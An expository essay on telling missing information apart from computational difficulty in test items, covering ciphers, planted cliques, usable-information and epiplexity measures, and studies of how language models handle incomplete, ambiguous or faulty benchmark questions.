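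An ordinary cipher scrambles a whole message with one short key, for instance of 128 bits. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 such keys. If the message is a page of English, almost certainly only the right key produces readable text, so the scrambled page determines the message. An unlimited computer would find it by trying every key, but a real one that tried 10^18 keys a second would need about ten trillion years. (With a three-letter message, many keys would produce YES and many others CAT, so information would be missing again.)

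Without the key, a page encrypted with either cipher looks like random letters, and everyone fails to read it. But a better method or a faster machine could help only with the ordinary cipher.

### A hidden group in a random network

The planted clique problem shows the boundary between missing information and computational difficulty more precisely. In one example, a network has a million people, and a coin toss decides whether each pair is linked. Then 50 people are chosen at random, and every pair among them is linked. The solver sees the finished network and has to name the 50.

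Fully linked groups also arise by chance. A network of this size has about 10^44 accidental groups of 20, so a hidden group of 20 could not be distinguished from them. The expected number of accidental groups of 50 is about 10^−133, so a hidden group of 50 is almost certainly the only one. The hidden group becomes identifiable at around 2 log₂ n members in a network of n people, which is about 40 here (Wein, 2025, *Computational Complexity of Statistics*). A computer with unlimited power could therefore find the hidden group of 50 by checking all of the roughly 10^235 possible groups of that size.

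A much quicker method is to look for people with unusually many links. Each member of the group has about 25 extra links, but the number of links per person varies by chance with a standard deviation of 500. The extra links stand out only if the group has at least about √n members, or 1,000 here. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, describe a 2015 method that finds groups as small as 0.61√n in little more time than it takes to read the network.

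To find a smaller group, the solver can guess some of its members and discard everyone who isn't linked to all of them. Each correct guess roughly halves the rest of the network but leaves only one fewer member to find. With 50 members among 10,000 people, one correct guess is enough, because it leaves 49 members among about 5,000 people, and 49 is about 0.69 times the square root of 5,000. An ordinary computer can try each of the 10,000 people as that guess.

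With 50 members among a million people, the solver needs eight correct guesses to narrow the search to the other 42 members among about 3,900 people. Even if the solver always picks the next person from the common contacts of those already picked, this takes about 10^26 attempts on average. A computer that performs 10^18 steps a second would need roughly 80 million years. These figures are rough because the 0.61 threshold strictly applies only as networks grow ever larger. Both networks contain enough information to find the members, but only the smaller one can be solved in practice.

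Better methods keep reducing the size of the smallest group that can be found quickly. Kunisky and Mao show how to find groups of 0.332√n in about n^2.37 steps, and known methods can find groups of any fixed fraction of √n if the exponent is allowed to rise. Most researchers believe that no fast method exists when the group becomes ever smaller relative to √n as n grows, but nobody has proved it. The best evidence is that broad classes of algorithm fail on such groups. Wein surveys one of these classes, algorithms based on simple counts of small patterns such as triangles, and warns that their failure doesn't prove that every fast algorithm fails.

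The kind of difficulty also depends on how the network is built. *Does robustness imply tractability?* (2017) considers a version where an opponent chooses all the links that don't involve the hidden group. The opponent can create decoys, such as other fully linked groups of 50, so the solver can't tell which group is real. In this version, the information is insufficient unless the group has at least roughly √n members. Finding a hidden group of 50 among a million people is therefore computationally hard if the other links are random, but impossible if an opponent chose them well.

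Hiding part of the network can also turn an easy problem into an impossible one. A group of 5,000 among a million people is easy to find because it is five times the square root of a million. If the solver sees only 10,000 people chosen at random, about 50 of them are members, and the solver has to start guessing. With only 1,000 people, about five are members, and the solver can't tell them apart from some eight billion accidental groups of five. *Finding Planted Cliques in Sublinear Time* (2020) uses this loss of information to argue that a solver who looks at too little of the network faces a problem with no known fast solution.

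### From Shannon information to usable information

Claude Shannon's information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The top card of a shuffled deck has log₂ 52 ≈ 5.7 bits of uncertainty. If someone reveals that it is red, 26 cards remain possible and the uncertainty falls to 4.7 bits, so the hint provides 1 bit of information.

Shannon information can't measure computational difficulty because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. It correctly counts zero bits about the contents in a message encrypted with a one-time pad, but it counts as many bits in a page under an ordinary cipher as in the same page in plain English. Or suppose an experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to hide a group of 50 in a network of a million people. The network carries almost a full bit about the result, although nobody could extract it in a human lifetime with known methods.

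Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the unlimited observer with a chosen family of models, V. For any model, its average surprise is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the right answer. H(Y) is the lowest average surprise that any model in V can achieve without seeing the question, and H(Y|X) is the lowest it can achieve with the question. The V-usable information is the difference:

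V-usable information = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

V-information equals Shannon information when V contains every possible function. An encrypted page has almost no V-information if V contains only ordinary language models. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls the measure an "observer-relative generalization of Shannon information".

Usable information can also depend on which part of a problem is given and which part must be found. Two large primes and their product carry the same Shannon information about each other. A modest computer can quickly find the product from the primes, but no published method can quickly find the primes from a large enough product.

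Decrypting a page increases its usable information. Xu and colleagues say that computation can therefore create usable information and violate the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing can't add information to data. *Data Checklist* (2024) replies that processing only makes existing information more usable, so it doesn't violate the theorem. This seems right, because the theorem is about Shannon information, which decryption doesn't increase.

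### Usable information in a single item

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, extend the measure to single items. They train a model twice on the same set of items, once with the questions and once with blank text in their place, so the second version learns only how common each answer is. For an item x with official answer y that neither version saw in training, the pointwise V-information is

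PVI = −log₂(probability of y without x) + log₂(probability of y with x).

Suppose the answer is yes or no and each is equally common, so the version without questions assigns the right answer a probability of 50%. If the other version assigns it 90%, the PVI is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 bits. If it assigns 10%, the PVI is 1 − 3.32 = −2.32 bits, meaning the prediction was worse with the question than without it. Higher values mean an easier item. A model that assigned the right answer 90% on nine such items and 10% on a tenth would average 0.53 bits, and this average estimates the usable information in the whole dataset.

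Ethayarajh and colleagues computed PVI with four fairly small language models, including BERT and GPT-2. In one dataset, SNLI, the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. In another, CoLA, the task is to decide whether a sentence is grammatical. The table gives the correlations between PVI values for the same items.

| Comparison | Correlation |
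|---|---|
| Different models, SNLI | above 0.80 |
| Different models, CoLA | 0.40 to 0.65 |
| Four training runs of BERT, SNLI | above 0.87 |
| Any two of the first five rounds of training, SNLI | above 0.80 |

The SNLI values evidently don't depend on one particular training run. Ethayarajh and colleagues say agreement is lower on CoLA because it has less usable information, which makes the estimates noisier. But all four models have a similar design and were trained on the same items, so a high correlation between them doesn't show that very different solvers would agree.

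PVI is less closely linked to human difficulty. SNLI items had a higher PVI on average when more human annotators agreed with the official answer, but Ethayarajh and colleagues show only this trend, not a correlation for single items. Annotators may also disagree because a sentence is ambiguous, which isn't the same as being hard.

A label error can produce a very low PVI. One SNLI item pairs a sentence about a laughing woman with "The woman is not laughing", which is wrongly labelled as following from the first sentence. The model rightly gave this label a low probability, about 0.1%, but the resulting PVI of −7.9 bits made the item one of the ten "hardest" in the test set.

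PVI also depends on the model's own answer, so to avoid circularity, an evaluator has to compute it with models that aren't being tested.

### Why a score of zero is ambiguous

Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely answers to three questions: whether tomorrow's coin toss will land heads, whether a message encrypted with a one-time pad orders an attack, and whether a page encrypted with an ordinary cipher does. A sensible model gives each answer a probability of 50%, so all three questions have a PVI of zero.

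Only a larger family of models can separate the three questions. If someone adds a program that breaks the ordinary cipher, the third question rises to 1 bit while the other two stay at zero. A success by any model, other than a lucky guess, proves that the item contained the information needed to answer it. If a larger family still scores zero, the answer may be missing or the family may still be too weak. Proving that the information is missing therefore requires an argument about how the item was made, such as that the sender chose the shifts at random.

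### Structure and apparent randomness

PVI measures how well a model predicts an answer, but not how much the model had to learn to do so. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure both for an observer with a limited number of computing steps, T. They consider all programs that can assign a probability to any possible dataset within T steps, and choose the one with the smallest value of

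program length in bits + average of log₂(1 / probability the program gives to the data).

The length of the winning program is the epiplexity, which measures the structure that an observer with this budget can find. The second term for the same program is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that observer. Both depend on the budget, unlike Kolmogorov complexity.

Suppose a simulation starts from 1,000 random bits and follows a simple rule to produce a million bits of data. The table gives invented figures for three programs that might describe those data.

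| Program | Length in bits | Bits left unpredicted | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every bit as a coin toss | 50 | 1,000,000 | 10^6 |
| Use a long list of common patterns | 20,000 | 700,000 | 10^9 |
| Work out the starting bits and rerun the simulation | 300 | 1,000 | 10^15 |

With a budget of 10^6 steps, only the first program is available, so the data look completely random. With 10^9 steps, the second program has the lowest total. The epiplexity rises from 50 to 20,000 bits, and the time-bounded entropy falls by 300,000 bits. With 10^15 steps, the third program has the lowest total and leaves only the 1,000 bits of the starting state unpredicted, which are the missing information. The other 999,000 bits also looked random at the smallest budget, but computation could account for them.

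Finzi and colleagues prove a similar result for pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from random bits. If a 128-bit seed produces a million-bit output, the output's Shannon entropy is at most 128 bits. But for an observer limited to fast programs, its time-bounded entropy is almost a million bits, and its epiplexity is close to that of a truly random string. Some ordinary ciphers are essentially one-time pads that use such a generator's output instead of random shifts. So for an observer with too small a budget, the two ciphers also look alike by these measures.

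### Estimating them with neural networks

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks. The simpler of their two methods records how many bits of surprise each piece of training data causes when the network first sees it, subtracts the surprise it causes after training, and adds up the differences to estimate epiplexity. If each of the first 1,000 words causes 12 bits of surprise at first and 9 bits after training, together they add 3,000 bits to the estimate. Finzi and colleagues use the trained network's surprise on new data to estimate the time-bounded entropy. They repeat this with different network sizes and amounts of training data, and keep the combination that fits the budget and has the lowest sum of the two estimates.

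The subtraction is a shortcut without a rigorous guarantee. A stricter method trains a second network on data generated by the first and counts the bits needed to describe that training, but it takes 2 to 10 times as long. The subtraction usually gives estimates several times larger, though the two methods tend to rank datasets similarly.

One experiment used rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. A fixed rule updates every cell from its own state and those of its two neighbours, and the networks had to predict the row after 48 updates. The starting row determines the result, so no information is missing. The networks quickly learned rule 15, which produces regular patterns. They made no progress on rule 30, as if its results were random noise. Rule 54 gave a mixture of regularity and apparent noise, and the networks learned steadily, with a high epiplexity. A short program could calculate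 any of these results exactly with about 3,000 simple updates. A trained network's failure can therefore be very poor evidence that information is missing, even when the calculation is short.

In another experiment with rule 30, Finzi and colleagues hid some of the starting cells from the network. With enough training, the network's remaining surprise fell to the number of hidden bits and stopped there. That number is the missing information, and any surprise above it had been due to computational difficulty. But the computation needed to reach this level grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. An evaluator who stopped training earlier and didn't know how many cells were hidden would have overestimated the missing information.

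A larger compute budget usually raises epiplexity and lowers time-bounded entropy, because the network can find more structure. An experiment with rule 54 was an exception. As the budget grew, the networks at first learned more about the patterns in the rows. Beyond a certain budget, a network that updated the row step by step became the better choice, and epiplexity suddenly dropped. A fall in epiplexity can therefore mean that the observer has found a simpler explanation, as in the last row of the table of three programs.

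Both measures apply to a probability distribution, or in practice to a whole dataset, rather than to one test item. An evaluator could calculate how improbable one answer is under the winning program, much as PVI does. But epiplexity can't be divided among the items, because one program describes them all. Finzi and colleagues add that one obvious way to define a time-limited measure of structure for a single string gives a trivial result for every string.

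### Facts that a solver could look up

The key to a cipher is a fact the solver lacks, and a model that has it can decrypt the message quickly. If every message in a dataset uses the same key, the family of all fast programs includes one with that key built in, so the messages have plenty of V-usable information. Finzi and colleagues object that this measure limits the time to use a model but not the time to find it. Their own estimates count the training as well, but their formal definition limits only the program's running time. A fast program with a 128-bit key built in could therefore still be the best program under that definition, although the key would add about 128 bits to its length.

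The same problem arises with ordinary facts. Suppose someone who has never heard of Canberra has to name the capital of Australia in a closed-book test. This person is missing information, because no amount of computation on the question alone would produce the name. If they have an atlas, the information is available, and the remaining difficulty is a short search. The contractors whom Kwa and colleagues timed were in much the same position with unfamiliar code.

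It is harder to settle whether a solver's memory should count as one of its permitted sources. If memory counts, the same question contains enough information for someone who learned the answer but not for someone who didn't, so missing information is no longer a property of the item. If memory doesn't count, almost every factual question in a closed-book exam lacks information, including those that nearly everyone answers correctly. The distinction is even less clear for language models, because a model may fail to produce a fact that was in its training data.

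Looking up an answer sometimes just saves a calculation. An unlimited computer could work out everything in a table of prime factors from the numbers themselves, so a solver without the table has a computational problem. A solver without an atlas lacks information, because no calculation from the question alone can replace the atlas. Finzi and colleagues cite an argument by Achille and Soatto (2025) that, in some settings, past data serves to reduce the time a new task takes rather than to reduce uncertainty. That argument fits the table of factors much better than the atlas.

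An evaluator can at least measure how much a source helps a particular model. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe a conditional version of usable information, which compares a model's predictions from one input with its predictions from that input plus another. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 50% from the question alone and 90% when it also sees an encyclopedia page. The page adds 0.85 bits for this item. The same page adds only 0.03 bits for a model that already knows the topic and goes from 95% to 97%. Because the gain depends on the model, it doesn't show whether the question itself lacks information.

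The most practical solution is to specify the same permitted sources for every solver before the test. In an open-book test, an answer in one of those sources isn't missing, and the time needed to find it is part of the item's difficulty. In a closed-book test, the evaluator can specify what solvers should know, such as a school syllabus, and treat failures to recall it as a lack of knowledge. Information is then missing only if the item and the specified knowledge together don't determine the answer. The evaluator still has to use judgment in choosing the syllabus, but the choice no longer depends on who takes the test.

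## Can missing information be detected in real test items?

Someone who builds a cipher or a random network can often prove what a solver could work out from it. Most test items don't allow such a proof, so an evaluator has to experiment. One group of solvers gets the item with more information, such as a document or a hint. Another gets the item with more computation, such as extra time for people, or longer reasoning or repeated attempts for AI models. A third gets the item with neither, for comparison.

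| What raises success | Likely explanation | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Only more information | The solvers lacked a fact they needed | Whether a much longer calculation could have replaced it |
| Only more computation | The solvers already had enough information | Whether it came from the item or from memory |
| Either one | The extra information saves work that solvers can also do themselves | Whether some of the solvers did lack a fact |
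| Neither | The item lacks some other fact, needs far more work or has a wrong official answer | Which of these is true, and whether anyone could solve the item |

A hint that helps doesn't prove that information was missing, because it may only save a calculation, as a table of prime factors does.

Extra attempts can also mislead, because someone who guesses at random on a question with four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. Evaluators should therefore score the average attempt or the most common answer, not the best attempt.

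An item may both lack a fact and need a long calculation. Suppose a question asks for the total cost of a 25-year mortgage but leaves out the interest rate. People given only an extra hour would fail, as would people given the rate but only ten seconds to answer. Only a fourth group, given both the rate and the extra hour, would succeed. Without that group, the item would look just like one with a wrong official answer.

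### Removing one fact and putting it back

Li, Kim and Wang (2025) made the items in *QuestBench* by withholding exactly one fact from each complete problem, so they knew what was missing. In the logic problems, the task is to work out from rules about a person called Alice whether she has some property. In the planning problems, it is to find the shortest way to rearrange a set of blocks. The rest are grade-school mathematics problems, written in words or as equations.

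Models had to pick the question that would supply the missing fact. In a separate test, Li and colleagues restored the fact and asked models to solve the problem. The table gives results for two models that reasoned step by step.

| | GPT-4o, right question | GPT-4o, solved with the fact | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, right question | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved with the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 32% | 76% | 37% | 79% |
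| Planning | 16% | 14% | 34% | 70% |
| Mathematics in words | 92% | 96% | 91% | 100% |

The logic and planning problems each lacked one fact. With that fact restored, GPT-4o solved most of the logic problems but still failed 86% of the planning problems, while Claude solved 70% of the planning problems. GPT-4o's remaining planning failures must be computational, since those problems now contained everything a solver needed. An item can therefore be difficult both because it lacks information and because of the computation it requires, and the computational difficulty may become visible only after someone supplies the missing fact.

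The logic results look better than they are because each answer is yes or no, so random guessing would get half of them right. Guessing the right question to ask is much less likely, because there are 38 properties to choose from on average.

Li and colleagues also examined whether models that can solve a complete problem know what to ask when a fact is missing. They kept only the problems that a model had solved with the fact restored, but its choice of questions on the logic problems hardly improved. They conclude that reasoning ability may not be enough for asking the right question. The logic result is weak evidence for this conclusion, because a problem could have several complete versions and was kept if the model solved just one of them. GPT-4o met this condition on 1,133 of the 1,150 logic problems, so almost none were removed.

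Asking models whether information is missing doesn't work reliably either. Li and colleagues gave models planning problems, about 42% of which lacked a needed fact, and let them answer "not sure". Without step-by-step reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave that answer on 4.6% of the problems and GPT-4o on 0.7%.

Newer models are better at detecting that information is missing, but they still underestimate how much. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to problems that lack up to four facts, and tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. On the incomplete logic problems, models answered that nothing was missing only 0.6% of the time. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model picked the right pair of facts on more than 40% of these problems. Huang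 and colleagues report that models answer the logic problems correctly once they have all the missing facts, so the failures come from the search for information.

A right answer doesn't prove that an item was complete. On MediQ, a set of medical cases that at first give the solver only part of the patient's record, a model with 30 billion parameters answered roughly 60% to 70% correctly from that part alone. A few symptoms may make one diagnosis likely without ruling out the others. Huang and colleagues guard against such guesses by giving the model several tasks with the same opening information but different hidden answers. If a description fits both influenza and a cold, a model that always answers "influenza" gets one task right and the other wrong. This check is useful to any evaluator who can write such variants.

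### Do solvers work longer when information is missing?

For *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed one number from each of 582 GSM8K problems, and people discarded any that a solver could still answer. Many reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, worked at length on the incomplete problems instead of quickly giving up. Working time therefore may not separate incomplete items from computationally hard ones.

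DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote an average of 1,226 tokens on the complete problems and 3,246 on the incomplete ones. It pointed out the missing information in only 16.5% of the incomplete problems. GPT-4o wrote about 200 tokens on both versions and pointed out the missing information in 46.9% of the incomplete ones. Fan and colleagues also tried formulas with undefined letters, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?" On 50 of these, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4,757 tokens and declined to give a value for only 6%.

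A model can reason at length and still detect missing information. OpenAI's o1 also more than doubled the length of its answers on incomplete GSM8K problems, but it flagged the missing information on 55.7% of them, the highest rate in the comparison.

These results are a reason to avoid measuring difficulty in reasoning tokens, the measure Wang and colleagues used for their puzzles. By that measure, deleting a number from a sum makes it harder, so an evaluator would mistake missing information for computational difficulty.

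How long people spend on a question doesn't show whether it is missing information either, according to Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. They analysed 83 people's responses to 24 questions, half of them unanswerable. People recognised unanswerable questions well above chance, though less reliably than answerable ones, and spent about the same time on both. On mathematics questions, they were perhaps slightly quicker when there was no answer.

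Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested reasoning models from six families. The estimated probability that the models reasoned longer on unanswerable questions was only 85%, so the effect is less clear than in the earlier study. The models typically identified what was missing within the first quarter of their reasoning, then continued. Training several small models to stop at that point shortened their reasoning by an average of 44% and made them better at declining to answer. The length of a model's answer therefore depends partly on its training, which is independent of the item.

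### Do models decline to answer?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions in total. One question is how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but the dog's weight is not given. A good response would ask for the weight or explain that the dose depends on it.

No model consistently declined to answer when it should have, and larger models were hardly better than small ones. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were trained from. The reasoning models declined 24% less often on average, and they declined less often even on mathematics and science questions.

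They then varied the amount of computation by changing how long the reasoning models could reason. Raising the limit for one model, s1.1, from 512 to 4,096 tokens helped it solve more of the answerable questions. On the unanswerable ones, the rate at which it declined to answer did not rise on one dataset and fell on another. The results for o1 were mixed. More computation therefore helped s1.1 when an answer existed, but the model mostly kept giving answers when none did. A score that counts any definite answer as progress would not show this difference.

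The models' reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but fail to decline unsolvable ones. An evaluator looking for incomplete items may therefore learn more from the reasoning than from the answer. But Kirichenko and colleagues found that counting doubts in the reasoning also produced more false alarms, especially with models whose training encourages them to question themselves.

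Even a correct refusal doesn't show that information is missing, because some questions in AbstentionBench rest on a false assumption and others ask for an opinion. A small language model judged whether each response was a refusal, with 88% accuracy on a sample that people had checked. That is accurate enough to detect large differences between models, but not to classify single items.

### More reasoning on questions of fact

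On a closed-book question about an obscure fact, a model either has the answer in memory or doesn't. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave 14 reasoning models different amounts of time to think about such questions. For most models, more time did not consistently improve accuracy. At the highest setting, o4-mini generated more than eight times as many reasoning tokens, but its score barely changed.

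Wrong answers often became more common with more reasoning. When GPT-5 mini's reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens on one set of questions, the share it answered incorrectly rose by over 15 percentage points. On the same set, 95% of gpt-oss-20b's new errors were on questions it had declined to answer after less reasoning. In some cases, the model proposed a tentative answer, invented details to support it and grew more confident.

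Zhao and colleagues explain the flat accuracy with an argument from information theory. If nothing in a question hints at the answer, as with a stranger's birthday, the model can only use what it stored during training. Reasoning rearranges that information without adding to it, just as decrypting a page adds no Shannon information.

The argument gives an upper limit, and a model may fall well short of it because it fails to recall stored information. Some extra reasoning did help. Two Gemini models gained more than six points on one set when their token limit rose from 256 to 1,024, partly because they had been running out of tokens before they finished, but doubling the limit again added nothing.

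The study also covers only half of the experiment, because no model received documents. Without a run that includes documents, an evaluator can't distinguish between a question whose answer the model never learned and one whose official answer is wrong, since accuracy on both would stay flat however long the model reasoned.

### GPQA and access to the web

In GPQA, a benchmark released in 2023, Rein and colleagues try to remove missing information by giving people web access and plenty of time. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who have or are working towards a doctorate in the subject. Other experts in the same subject answered about 65% correctly. Non-experts with doctoral-level training in a different subject had unrestricted web access and spent more than half an hour per question on average, but scored 34%, compared with 25% for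 guessing.

The design rules out questions that a quick search would answer, but it doesn't show that the non-experts had all the information they needed. Someone who doesn't know a technical term can't search for it and may not recognise the right page. If the whole web counts as a permitted source, their difficulty lay in finding and understanding the material. "Missing information" is a poor name for what a physicist lacks if they need two years of chemistry to follow a page.

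GPQA also had no comparison group without web access, so its results don't show how much the web helped. Another informative condition would give non-experts exactly the pages an expert would use. If they still failed, the facts alone would not be enough.

By late 2025, developers were reporting scores above 90% for their best models on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. If a model reaches such a score without searching the web, the questions and its training together must contain enough information for most of the answers. The score doesn't show whether the model worked out the answers or had already seen them, because the questions have been public since 2023.

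The Diamond subset keeps questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Requiring the experts to agree should remove many faulty questions, but keeping only questions that most non-experts failed widens the gap between the two groups by design, much as the filter for Humanity's Last Exam did for people and models.

### Ambiguous items

"What is half of two plus two?" has two defensible answers, 3 and 2. Li and colleagues distinguish this ambiguity from missing information. An ambiguous question has several readings, each of which may determine an answer, while an incomplete question has a single reading that doesn't determine one.

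Ambiguous items divide people, but a few raters are not enough to detect this. If a question splits the public exactly in half, three randomly chosen raters will still all agree a quarter of the time. If 90% of the public would give the same answer, three raters will disagree 27% of the time. With 100 raters, the typical error in the measured share is 5 percentage points for the first question and 3 for the second, so the two are easy to tell apart.

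In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), researchers at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied a related problem, how to divide a fixed number of human ratings among items when comparing two AI models. With 6,000 ratings, for example, an evaluator could have three people rate each of 2,000 items or 100 people rate each of 60 items. The researchers simulated raters and models for seven real datasets and found that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item can make a comparison more reproducible than collecting fewer ratings per item on more items.

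The best number of ratings per item also depends on how the simulation treats raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for each rater's habits across items, since a strict rater tends to be strict throughout. On the DICES dataset, this raised the best number from 40 to 100 for one measure of error.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) recommends the opposite. Rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. But its data had only three ratings per document, so it couldn't test what happens with dozens. Both results may be right for their own data, since extra ratings matter most where people disagree.

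All three studies are about comparing models reliably, and none includes a test for whether a single item is ambiguous. Disagreement alone doesn't show ambiguity, because people also disagree on hard questions that have one clear answer. An evaluator could show the raters a worked solution and ask again. Most should then accept the same answer to a hard question, but with "half of two plus two", many would reasonably object that they had read the question differently.

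### Faulty items

A wrong official answer produces the pattern in the last row of the table above. No document or extra time raises the measured score. More computation may even lower it, if solvers who had been reaching the official answer by mistake now find the correct one and are marked wrong.

People can catch many of these faults by solving the item themselves. For QuestBench, Li and colleagues had annotators attempt each mathematics problem, and discarded any problem that an annotator found ambiguous or answered differently from the official solution. This works for grade-school problems, but it is far more expensive for software tasks or research-level mathematics, where reviewers' answers may be wrong more often than the official ones.

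In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 items from SWE-bench, the larger collection that SWE-bench Verified was drawn from. The review flagged 38% of the items because the description left out important details, and 61% because the automatic tests might reject a correct solution. Three developers rated each item and OpenAI used the most severe rating, so one strict reviewer was enough to flag an item, but the reviewers may also have missed some faults.

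Missing information can be hard to distinguish from a faulty grader. Suppose a test accepts a program only if it prints one exact error message, and the description never mentions that message. Either adding the message to the description or making the test more tolerant would fix the item. The experiment would class the fault as missing information, because solvers who saw the message would pass.

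### Can hardness scores find the cause?

Reviewing every item is slow, so researchers have looked for patterns in how models learn. In *Dataset Cartography* (2020), Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues recorded the probability a model gave to each item's official answer after each of several passes through the training data. They then placed each item on a map according to the average and spread of these probabilities.

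If the probabilities for an item are 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, the average is 0.5 and the spread (standard deviation) is 0.32. The paper calls such items ambiguous, referring to the model's changing predictions rather than the item's meaning. An item that stays near 0.95 is easy to learn, and one that stays near 0.05 is hard to learn. Mislabelled items tend to be hard to learn because what the model learns from the other items contradicts the official answer. Correctly labelled items that are unusual or demanding can also be hard to learn, so reviewers still have to read the items that the map identifies as possibly mislabelled.

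*Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) tests how well such scores identify different causes of hardness. It distinguishes mislabelled items, items outside the distribution the dataset is meant to cover, and atypical items, which belong in the dataset but are rare. In a collection of animal photographs, a cat labelled "dog" is mislabelled, an X-ray of a hand is out of distribution, and a cat seen from directly below is atypical.

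The researchers created the hard items themselves, for instance by changing labels, so they knew which items each score should pick out. They compared 13 scoring methods on eight types of hardness, in more than 14,000 setups, and found that the methods had different strengths and weaknesses. An evaluator therefore has to suspect a particular cause of hardness before choosing a score. A method that finds changed labels among ordinary photographs may also give a high score to a correctly labelled photograph of a cat seen from below, so the score alone doesn't show which photograph needs a new label.

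The three causes don't include missing information. A photograph too dark to show any animal could get the same score as a mislabelled one, since the model can't predict either label. A brighter photograph of the same scene would show which problem the item had, as in the information half of the experiment.

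## Why is there no general method?

There are many ways to score an item's difficulty, but *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey of how developers select training data, reports that no rigorous definition is universally accepted. This matters because different methods often give conflicting scores for the same items.

### Annotators and models

*Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez, 2025) compared 11 measures of difficulty on three datasets. In SNLI and MNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. In DynaSent, the task is to judge whether a text is positive, negative or neutral.

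Two of the measures came from the annotators who labelled the items. The simpler one is the share of annotators who did not choose the most popular label, so an item scores 0.4 if 60 of 100 annotators chose that label. The other nine measures came from 29 fairly small language models. Four of these do not use the official answer, and include how uncertain the models' predictions are and how much the predictions differ between models. The other five use the official answer, and include how many models fail the item and how late in training they start to get it right.

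Measures that use the official answer agreed closely with one another, with rank correlations above 0.9 on SNLI and MNLI. Correlations between annotator-based and model-based measures were much lower, ranging from 0.18 to 0.44 on SNLI, −0.02 to 0.25 on MNLI, and −0.13 to 0.23 on DynaSent.

Measures that ignore the official answer did worst in most cases, because they can't distinguish confident right answers from confident wrong ones. Suppose all 29 models are sure that one sentence contradicts another. The item is as easy as possible if the official answer is "contradicts" and as hard as possible if it is "follows", but a measure of the models' uncertainty gives the same low score in both cases.

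The models tended to fail items that divided the annotators. When one SNLI item that most of the larger models failed is paired with one that most of them solved, the failed item has more annotator disagreement about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But part of this link comes from the scoring, because the official answer is the annotators' majority label. If the annotators split 51 to 49, a model that gives the minority label counts as failing.

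Mickus and colleagues also trained the models to predict what share of annotators chose each label, but on DynaSent this raised the highest correlation only from 0.19 to 0.23. DynaSent has just five annotations per item, which makes its measure of disagreement noisy, and more accurate models might agree better with people. Some of the gap would probably remain, though, because ambiguity can make annotators disagree, while models can fail on sentences that are clear.

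### Does training on easy items help with hard ones?

The choice of difficulty measure can also affect practical conclusions. Correct answers to hard questions are expensive to collect, so developers want to know whether they can train a model on easy questions instead.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) uses seven measures of hardness. Six come from people or from the text: school grade, an expert's rating, the type of thinking required, the number of reasoning steps, and the lengths of the question and the answer. The seventh depends on how much probability other language models assign to the right answer. Models did worse on harder items by nearly every measure, but the measures correlated fairly weakly with one another.

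They then compared easy and hard training by the share of the possible gain that easy training achieves:

share recovered = (accuracy after easy training − accuracy without training) / (accuracy after hard training − accuracy without training).

The table gives results for Meta's Llama 2 70B model on college science and mathematics questions. "Training" here means putting ten example questions with their answers in the prompt.

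| Level of the examples | Accuracy on college questions | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 48.3% | 0% |
| Third grade | 51.3% | 57% |
| Eighth grade | 52.2% | 74% |
| High school | 53.5% | 98% |
| College | 53.6% | 100% |

High-school examples helped almost as much as college examples. Across the six measures that don't rely on models, easy examples usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gain.

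Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reached a much less encouraging conclusion in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They fitted the Rasch model to the answers of more than 4,000 language models on each of six datasets and divided each dataset into ten groups by difficulty. They then trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

Training mostly helped with items of similar difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, a model trained on the easiest tenth of items did well on neighbouring groups, but its results quickly worsened from the middle of the difficulty scale upwards. On another dataset, BBH, training on the hardest items made models worse at easy ones.

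### How much of the conflict comes from the yardstick?

Kordi and colleagues suggest that human difficulty labels partly explain why training on easy items can look surprisingly effective. If the labels are unrelated to how hard items are for models, an "easy" and a "hard" training set contain much the same mix of difficulty for a model, and training on either would give similar results.

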